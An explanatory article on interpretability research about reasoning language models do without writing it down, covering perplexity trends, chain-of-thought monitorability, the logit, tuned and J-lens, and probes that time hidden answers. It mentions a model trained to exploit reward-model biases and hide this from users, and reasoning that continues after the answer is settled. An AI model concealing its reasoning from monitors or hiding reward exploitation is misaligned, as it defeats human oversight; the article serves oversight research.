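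A model's score on a bare question understates its no-CoT ability, since the same network does better when given a few hundred meaningless tokens. In ordinary use, a model usually has plenty of earlier text, and it could do this extra computation at those token positions. These experiments don't test whether it does so when the text has another purpose.

### What a correct immediate answer establishes

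Suppose researchers remove the shortcuts from a large set of two-hop questions, and a model still answers immediately and correctly far more often than guessing would allow. The network must then have combined the two facts between reading the question and writing the first token of the answer. A single correct answer is much weaker evidence, because it could be a lucky guess.

Even a perfect score doesn't show how the model reached its answers, because a chain of ten lookups doesn't have to take ten steps in sequence. When the prompt contains all the links, a network could in principle join neighbouring links in parallel, giving it jumps of two links after one round, four after two, eight after three and sixteen after four. Four rounds would then be enough for ten lookups, and some of the intermediate results would never appear separately on the way from the start to the answer. Arithmetic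 can also be done in parallel, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to reach 95.

The score also can't show whether the model represented the bridge in a recognisable form. Researchers have to look inside the network for that. Yang and colleagues did, and they found a clear representation of the bridge more often for the types of question that models answered well. This fits the idea that the models were making the hops, but only an intervention on the representation can test whether the answer depended on it.

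A model may also fail because it lacks one of the facts, ignores the instruction to answer at once, or needs only some filler text before its answer. A low score without chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence that the model must reason where people can read it.

### Better prediction and less need to write

No-CoT ability seems to rise as models get better at predicting text, which is what the first and largest stage of training teaches them. The standard measure of this is perplexity. Take a text that the model hasn't seen, and note the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

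log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model's log-perplexity would be 0 if it gave every correct token a probability of 1, and about 0.82 if it gave each one a probability of 0.44, as in the textbook example with "all".

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its base models, the networks before any later training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model gave the correct next token was 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively. The changes look small because they are averaged over every token in the test text, and most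 tokens require no difficult reasoning.

Predicting a few tokens does require several unwritten steps. If a text reads "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" and continues with "49", a model that can work out the answer in one forward pass will predict the next token better than one that can't. Perplexity measures prediction without a chain of thought, so training to lower it rewards hidden computation wherever the text skips a step.

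OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a written chain of thought (no-CoT reasoning) improves as base-model perplexity falls, and also with some changes to a network's architecture. The researchers treat no-CoT ability as an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor through its written reasoning. Their second proxy is the model's ability to control what it writes in that reasoning. Based on both proxies, they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

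Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and how well the finished models built from them perform without a chain of thought. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the post includes a check on 25 open-weight models and estimates that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take humans about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without visible reasoning.

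Perplexity is hard to compare across models, though. Models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores on the same text, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out, and OpenAI's set of unseen text was small. The correlation also doesn't show what causes no-CoT ability. Larger networks trained on more data tend to predict text better, and their no-CoT ability may come from their size, their data or both.

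GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs the same layers more than once and so allows more steps before each token. According to Barlark, OpenAI's trend line runs close to Astra partly because Astra was one of the models used to draw it. When draganover drew the line from earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark. If that result is right, better prediction explains only part of Astra's jump, and a developer could keep perplexity the same and still build a model that needs to write down less of its reasoning.

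## How can a hidden intermediate result be read as words?

When a model has to write down less, its readers depend more on tools that can read its activations. Activations are hard to read because they have no labels. In the spider sentence, for example, usually no single number in the model's state stands for "spider". The network turns a vector into token scores only at the end, with the unembedding. A lens is a fixed map that does this at an earlier layer, turning an activation into a ranked list of tokens. For the spider sentence, the list might begin with "spider" and "legs".

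### The logit lens

The simplest version is the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the activation h at a middle layer and applies the network's final steps to it directly:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Tokens whose rows point in much the same direction as the vector therefore score highest. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

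Because layers only add to the residual stream, this readout is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method assumes that a middle layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer, which is reasonable near the end of the network but often false earlier. For example, a network's vectors might have just two numbers, and its unembedding might use the first as the score for "spider". If layer 20 represents a spider by setting the second number to 1, and layer 30 adds the second number to the first, then the vector at layer 20 is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero there, although the network has already identified the animal.

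*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the AI platform Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The tutorial shows results from layer 15 onward. In the lower of these layers, the lens gave words that could come next in almost any sentence, such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

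### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to fix the problem in 2023 with the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for every layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens is therefore good at showing how early the output becomes predictable. It is much worse at showing intermediate results, because the map learns to use anything in the activations that helps predict the output, even if the network hasn't computed that output yet. If activations that represent a spider in a question about legs usually come before "8", the map can learn to translate them into "8" instead of "spider".

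Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found this problem when they compared lenses for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One prompt was a two-hop question with the bridge "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the way through the network. "Mars" appeared in its list at some layers, but below its predictions of the output. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58 percent of the way through, then showed "Mars", followed by "red".

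In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly used the activation. Its matrix A left the activation almost unchanged, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b, its readout nearly matched the logit lens's. Because b is the same for every activation, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens there by favouring the same tokens every time.

### The J-lens

The J-lens, or Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures cause and effect instead of using a map trained to predict the output. Changing an activation slightly changes the last layer's vector at the same position and at later ones. For small changes, the effect is nearly proportional to the change, so it can be described by a table of numbers called the Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final vector changes per unit change in the j-th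 number of the activation.

The Jacobian is different for every text and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues took the average:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at position t in the chosen layer, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The average covers all such pairs in 1,000 passages, each 128 tokens long, from text like that used in training. This gives one matrix per layer, which stays fixed from then on. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the usual final steps:

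J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the two-number network, a change in the second number at layer 20 changes both numbers at the end, so J has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying J by the activation (0, 1) gives (1, 1), and "spider" now gets a score of 1.

Each row of the matrix W_U J is the J-lens vector of one token. The supplement to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), a comparison of language and vision models, explains that this vector is the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the token's score most on average. Let u be the token's row in the unembedding, adjusted for the fixed part of the normalization. In one context with Jacobian C, a small change d in the activation changes the token's score by u · (C d), which equals (Cᵀu) · d.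 The score therefore rises fastest in the direction Cᵀu. Averaging Cᵀu over all contexts gives Jᵀu, the J-lens vector.

### Why average over contexts?

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the concept's particular effects in that prompt. In the spider sentence, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely, so a lens built from that sentence alone might read "spider" as "8". In a story about a bathtub or an article about silk, strengthening "spider" would favour other words. When researchers average over many texts, these particular effects largely cancel out, leaving the effect the texts share, which is that the model becomes more likely to write "spider" at some point.

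Including later positions also helps, because a model often looks up facts well before it needs them. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to assess the study, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although that word is very unlikely to come next. The reviewer concludes from the study's own tests of different versions of the lens that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions.

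The tuned lens also learns from many texts, so averaging can't be the whole reason why the J-lens shows intermediate results. According to the reviewer, the two methods measure different things. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so it picks up everything that tends to follow when the model represents basketball. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures only the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly. That change is too small to set off the further processing that would lead to new associations.

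In practice, the average needs few texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages were enough for the J-lens to beat both alternatives, with modest gains after that, and the reviewer considers even one passage respectable. A single passage still provides many pairs of positions to average over, with 8,256 in a passage of 128 tokens.

### The running examples

The clearest readout of a calculation comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which had to answer (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 immediately. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so that layer 71 is 71 percent of the way through the network. At the last token of the prompt, none of the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked high in roughly the first third of the layers. All three then climbed the ranking together. The value 21 reached first place at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and by 49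 only in the final layers.

This order is hard to explain as a side effect of the answer, because 21 and 42 aren't plausible next tokens after the equals sign. But the values climb in rank together, so a high rank alone doesn't show that the model has finished calculating a value. The sampled layers are also about four percent of the network's depth apart, so the change from one value to the next may be less sharp than it looks.

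The researchers used the J-lens to trace how the parts of the same sum fed into one another in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The value 42 received input from 21 and from the word "doubled", which suggests that the model had combined "times" and "2" into a single operation. Neither the 2 nor the 4 appeared in the readout. For the first addition, the readout showed only the result, so most of that step apparently took place in a form the lens can't read. Near misses such as 26 and 29 appeared in the same cluster as 21.

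For the spider sentence, "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* found "spiders" in the J-lens readout from layer 21, ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. That is about five layers before the logit lens showed the bridge. At layer 25 the readout changed to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, also reports "spiders" as the top entry when a Qwen model answers the question without writing any reasoning.

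In the rhyme about the soldier, the J-lens showed the planned word, "fight", at the line break, where the next token reveals little about the rhyme. The tuned lens showed only blank space there.

The lens can also reveal a value that the text doesn't need. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". Early in the readable range of layers, the top words were "arithmetic" and "math", followed later by "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token to be copied. The model wrote only the sentence, so its output contained no sign of the calculation.

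When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked at the top of the readout across a range of layers, along with words for the activity itself, such as "imagine" and "thinking". Such words almost never appeared when the topic wasn't mentioned. But mentioning a topic without an instruction to think about it was nearly as effective at making them appear. A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is deliberately following an instruction to think about something.

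The method also detects judgements the model wasn't asked to make. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the word "ERROR" appears in the readout when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out.

### Where in the network the readouts make sense

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts make sense from roughly 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues based these limits on several measurements. In the first third of the network, scores are spread over the vocabulary much as random numbers would be. After that, they concentrate on a few tokens, and the same word often stays on top for several positions in a row, as you would expect if it described a topic and not just the current token. In the last few layers, the readout shifts to predicting the next token.

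These measurements all depend on the lens, so the lower limit might be a flaw in the method. To check, the researchers ran a test that didn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's starting vector with a blend of two countries' vectors, varying the proportions from all of one to all of the other. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. Something in the network does change at that depth, but earlier layers may still contain content that could be put into words.

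### The J-space

A ranking includes every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't show how many of them the activation represents. To estimate that number, researchers try to rebuild the activation from J-lens vectors. There are more of these vectors than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of unlimited size could reproduce almost any activation in many different ways. The reconstruction is therefore informative only if it uses few vectors.

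Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all vectors of the form

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

where each v is the J-lens vector of some token, no coefficient c is negative, and k is small, usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. Despite its name, the J-space isn't a separate region of the network. It is a way of dividing up the same activations.

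The researchers got the number 25 by adding J-lens vectors to the mixture one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. Together, those vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activation's variance than the same number of random directions.

Variance measures how much the numbers vary, not how much they matter, so, as *J-Space* points out, this doesn't mean that the J-space contains a tenth of the model's information. But the lens clearly can't put most of the activation into words. In the rest, the researchers found many components for grammar and bookkeeping, such as one that responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation.

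The figure also doesn't mean that the model can hold 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave it lists of 80 words and counted how many ranked among the top 25 tokens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at a time across all the layers in the readable range, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. After just "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". A related word in the readout may therefore reflect the general topic, and finding "ant" next to "spider" needn't mean that the model has considered ants.

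A calculation seems to take up more room than a topic does. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and calculate 3² − 2 while copying text, the two rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied text in 72 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent when the calculation was the only task.

### How the lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known, single-token intermediate result that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered two-hop facts, associations, translation between languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. For each prompt, the researchers chose one position and checked whether the right word was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k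 into a score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the right word first.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and associations, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing for associations and rhymes, where the token after the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break. A lens that is good at predicting the model's output is evidently not the best one for finding the steps before it. The tuned lens, which is designed to predict the model's next token, did best at that task at every depth, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network.

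The J-lens outperforms the logit lens most between about layers 38 and 58, where the logit lens mostly gives noise. From about layer 62 on, their results increasingly agree. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens very useful in practice, but it can miss important things. They applied both lenses to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system and to hide this from users. At the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 tokens of the J-lens, but never among those of the logit lens.

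The scores measure how often a lens misses a word it should list, but not how often it lists a concept the model didn't use. The reviewer expects many such false positives and recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

### Results on open models

In the fullest independent test, the review's author and two colleagues built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They confirmed the main claims but got mixed results on the detailed tests. The lens found intermediate results in translation and misspelled words. It scored poorly on associations, but the reviewer counts this as a success because the test accepted only one answer and the words near the top of its ranking were often relevant. The evidence for two-hop facts was weak, perhaps because many of the test questions linked closely related words such as "France" and "Paris".

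The arithmetic and rhyming tests failed. The reviewer suggests that a mistake in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities may be the cause. Until someone repeats these tests successfully, the best examples of hidden steps in sequence, including 21, 42 and 49, come only from Anthropic's work with its own models. Anyone can try, since Neuronpedia offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models.

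*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports a more negative result. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all eleven layers tested. In the medium version, it did slightly better at one of 23 layers. But the test measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had also found that the J-lens does this poorly. The J-lens also lost a second test, on tokens up to five places ahead. That result counts more against it, because its matrix includes effects on later positions. Neither test looked for intermediate results, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The post therefore gives little reason to doubt the Claude readouts, but it shows that the J-lens isn't better for every purpose or every model.

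The post also shows that a lens can score well simply by favouring common tokens. When the author kept only the largest one percent of the numbers in the J-lens matrix, the lens appeared to win at seven of the eleven layers. Yet over 60 prompts it put only nine different tokens in first place, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Researchers therefore need to look at the words themselves as well as the score.

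### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens covers only single-token concepts, so Gurnee and colleagues found "blackmail" in the readout only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Many models also split numbers into separate digits. In such a model, 21 has no token of its own, so the lens couldn't list it even if the model had worked it out.

The researchers tried to get around this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the ends of these passages and calculated the direction that best separated them from the endings for other words. This lens showed "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" in full, and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it depends on correlation and sometimes shows the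 final answer instead of the intermediate result. Another extension trains a second model to describe an activation in phrases, which avoids a fixed vocabulary but takes much more computation.

A list also doesn't show how its words are related. If the readout contains "spider", "ant", "eight" and "six", it doesn't show which animal the model has matched with which number. Gurnee and colleagues think models may well represent such relations in a form that this kind of list can't capture. The order of the words within a readout doesn't help, because it reflects only their scores. The order across layers is more informative, as in the sum, but it still doesn't show which operation turned 21 into 42.

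Some readouts make no sense to anyone. The researchers don't know whether these are noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how common they are. When they gave the J-lens to an AI system that audits other models, they told it to look for groups of related words and to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or neighbouring positions. This guards against random noise, but people can still pick out the words that fit what they expect.

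It is also unclear why the J-lens finds no readable words in the early layers. The network may need the first third of its layers to form concepts that it could put into words. Or the concepts may already be there in a form that the J-lens can't read, because a single averaged matrix poorly approximates so many layers of processing.

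## Does a model hold a result before it writes it in its reasoning?

A lens lists whichever words an activation favours, so it is a poor tool for finding when a particular result first appears. Researchers usually train probes to detect that result instead. They apply the probes at successive points in a chain of thought to estimate when the result becomes readable, then compare that with when the model writes it. In some studies the result appears one token before the model writes it, while in others the final answer is readable before the reasoning begins. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in what researchers trained the probes to detect.

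### How to time a hidden value

Suppose a model solves (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 in writing: "4 + 17 = 21, 21 * 2 = 42, 42 + 7 = 49". To find out when 42 first appears in its activations, researchers would give it thousands of problems of the same form with different numbers. From every run they would save the activation h at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the question, and label it with that problem's doubled sum. A linear probe calculates a score for each possible value k,

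score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

and picks the value with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights w(k) and the constants b(k) so that the picks match the labels as often as possible, while the language model stays unchanged. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new problems, and repeat the procedure with a separate probe for every other layer and position.

Plotting the best layer's accuracy against position gives a timing curve. If accuracy stays near chance until the equals sign before "42" and then jumps to 95 percent, the model probably works out the value as it writes. If accuracy is already 95 percent at the end of the question, the value was present more than a line before the model wrote it. Researchers often summarise the curve by the first position where accuracy passes a threshold.

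The curve describes a set of problems, so it can hide what happens in a single chain. A slow climb from 50 to 100 percent could mean that the model settles on each answer gradually, or that it settles abruptly but at a different place in each chain.

### Values that appear as the model writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, applied this method to problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to set out the solution. For the problem above, that meant copying the equations, writing B = 5, substituting it and writing A = 6. Every value was a single digit. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 new ones.

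The best probe for A was only 17.9 percent accurate before Qwen2.5-7B began its solution, but accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent during the solution. Results were similar in the other eight models, which have 3 to 34 billion parameters. In five of them, accuracy before the solution was exactly 17.8 percent, probably because the probes had just learned to guess the most common digit. B takes only one addition to compute, and it was partly readable before the solution, with accuracies from 29 to 67 percent. Accuracy for B passed the 90 percent threshold only during the solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, this happened one token before the model wrote the value, but any model must compute its next token before writing it.

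The partial early reading of B seems to have mattered little. When Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations at B's equation in the question with those from another problem, the value Qwen2.5-7B wrote for B hardly ever changed. It did change when they replaced the activations at the copied equation in the solution. In models from other families, the question had a weak influence.

This is good evidence that the models used the written steps to solve these problems. But the prompt told them to write every step, so they had little need to calculate ahead, and the experiment doesn't rule out that they could have.

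In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the study's twelve tasks. Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes an activation through a small trained network and then through the model's own unembedding. In a task called Parity, the model counts in writing how many times a digit occurs in a list, then says whether the total is even or odd. Just before the final count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 51 percent, which is no better than chance. Just after it, the probability was 94 percent for Qwen3-32B and 97 percent for the trained model. The question contained the whole list, so a model that counted ahead internally could have had the answer much earlier.

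On questions of common knowledge, a probe could partly read the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues consider this a vague impression rather than a hidden plan, because on almost every task the probe's early reading was less accurate than the model's reply when it had to answer immediately. But the reading could also have been less accurate because the probe missed some of what the activations held.

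### Answers that are readable from the start

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. They applied a probe at the last token before the reasoning to predict the answer the model would eventually give. The table shows the probe's AUC scores, averaged over the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

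| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The early reading is weakest for logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helps the models most. That fits the arithmetic results. But writing helps almost as much on the sports questions, and their answers are still highly predictable, so the benefit of written reasoning can't fully explain why the early reading is weaker on some tasks.

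Cox and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations while the models reasoned. This often flipped the answer, and the reasoning sometimes included a made-up claim that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Random directions of the same size flipped fewer answers, though at high strength they flipped about half, as you would expect if the model were guessing. The probe's direction clearly affects the answer, but the researchers added it at every token of the reasoning, so the test doesn't show that the original answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

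A similar result exists for actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call a software tool or reply without one. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. A linear probe predicted the choice before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.95 in three. The AUC dipped when the reasoning was about 5 percent complete and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early and late predictions agreed in over 80 percent of cases, so the reasoning may have changed some decisions.

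It is less clear that the early signal is a decision. The prompt contains both the request and the list of available tools, which is sometimes empty, so a probe could do well by detecting that a tool fits the request before the model has decided to use it. Esakkiraja and colleagues also calculated the difference between the average activation before a tool call and the average before a reply without one. They added this difference to the activations to encourage a tool call, or subtracted it to discourage one. At the strongest setting, this changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether they added or subtracted the difference. Using an unrelated direction instead changed none. As in the yes/no experiment, they kept altering the activations while the model reasoned.

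### Predicting success

A probe can also predict whether the model's answer will be right, without identifying the answer. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, using sets in which the model solved exactly half the problems. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text.

| Model | Problems | BERT, from the text | Probe, before the first token |
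|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Algebra | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Algebra | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe was more accurate than BERT in every comparison, by 4.3 points on average, but BERT alone achieved about three quarters of the probe's margin over guessing. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe's accuracy was no higher at the end of the chain (75.9 percent) than before it began. That flat curve suggests the probe mostly detects how hard the problem is.

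Other work supports this interpretation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict GPT-OSS-20B's success on mathematics questions from its activations at the end of the question, before it wrote anything. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6 to 92.0 percent but lowered the probe's AUC from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe was thus less able to predict success when the model did more of its reasoning in writing. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), surface features of the problem explained about half the variation in a difficulty probe's output, and pushing activations along the probe's direction did not change the length of the reasoning.

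"Will fail" also covers different kinds of failure, because a model may lack the ability, have an unlucky attempt, or make one fatal mistake in an otherwise sound solution. Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that a standard correctness probe, read halfway through an attempt, missed 81 percent of the failures caused by a single fatal step and 47 percent of those where another attempt would have succeeded. A probe trained differently on the same activations missed a larger share of the second kind than of the first. How well a probe catches each kind of failure therefore depends partly on its training.

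### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

If the answer can be read from a model's activations early in its reasoning, the rest of the reasoning may contribute little. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which combines the activations up to a chosen point and learns how much weight to give each. A failed single-token probe is weak evidence that the answer is missing, because the information may be spread over many positions or present at only a few.

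The researchers compared the attention probe with a language model that read the same text and reported which answer, if any, the text had reached. On MMLU, a test mostly of recalled knowledge, the probe was far ahead of this reader from the start. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90 percent at the beginning and never dropped below that. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together. The difference between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B.

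Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal this. The word suggests a show for an audience, which the experiment doesn't test. At least some of the hesitation in the text reflected real uncertainty, because the model reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often in the responses where the probe was confident throughout.

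Difficulty may not be the main factor in how early a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut each chain of reasoning short after every sentence to see what the model would answer, and kept only chains where the reasoning had improved the result. The model usually switched to its final answer within one sentence, often near the middle of the chain. Gemma 4 26B reached that sentence after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent. The model family mattered more than the task. Attention probes could use the activations to distinguish whether a model had no guess, a passing guess or its final one.

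Wrong numbers after the turning point could still change the model's answer, so the remaining text seems to have more influence than the little to none that Scalena and colleagues describe. When they altered a fifth of the numbers after that point, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95 percent of runs, compared with 61 percent when they altered the same share before it. When they altered half of the later numbers, it kept its answer in 72 percent of runs.

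Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view with the logit lens in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal reading and the text matched at 61.9 percent of steps on whether the model had reached the correct answer. Most of the mismatches they flagged came after the internal reading had stabilised. The two matched less often where written reasoning helped more, the opposite of what the difficulty explanation predicts. The measure is crude because it counts the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appears anywhere in it, even if the model is only considering it.

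An answer can also be readable before the model can reliably give it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied written arithmetic and found that the answer the model gave when asked partway through its reasoning changed considerably as the reasoning went on, and usually became stably correct only near the end.

### Why the curves differ

Most of these results make sense if a model can settle early on an answer it can work out in one forward pass, but has to write when a task needs more. One pass is enough to recall a historical term but may not be enough to count digits in a long list. The arithmetic problems fit this explanation less well, because many models can do a two-step sum in one pass. Their late curves may be due more to the prescribed format than to any limit on hidden calculation.

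What a probe's success shows depends on its target as well as the task. For (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, a probe could predict whether the answer is above 30 from the rough size of the numbers, and whether the model will get it right from the length of the expression, without the network having calculated 21, 42 or 49. A probe that picks 42 from a hundred possible values needs much more specific information. So a probe for success can work before the first token even if a probe for an intermediate value fails until the model is about to write that value. Predicting a yes/no outcome early isn't evidence that the model has already worked through the steps.

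### The answer or the next word?

When a model weighs several options in writing, its activations must contain the option it is about to name. If that option is also the final answer, a probe for the final answer can succeed just by detecting the next option. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the next option from the final answer by using puzzles in which models name wrong candidates before the right one. They trained two probes at the token just before the first wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer.

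In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6 percent of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. To check whether the second probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the Qwen activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7 percent. The probe could therefore have detected a fairly faint signal of that kind, but it might have missed one in another form.

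The order reversed with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, using a probe that read all the preceding reasoning. Where the next letter mentioned differed from the final answer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23. The probe for the final answer was well above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. This supports others' findings of early answers on MMLU, since the next word can't explain them. The model, task and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

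### What a timing claim needs

Attention carries information about the question to every later position, so a probe in the middle of a chain may only be detecting that information. Researchers therefore need to compare it with a probe on the question alone, because only an improvement over that baseline can come from something that arose during the reasoning. Tele-Lens, for example, seemed to predict early on how long the reasoning for Parity would be, but that length depends on the number of digits in the question. The prediction failed in a task without this shortcut.

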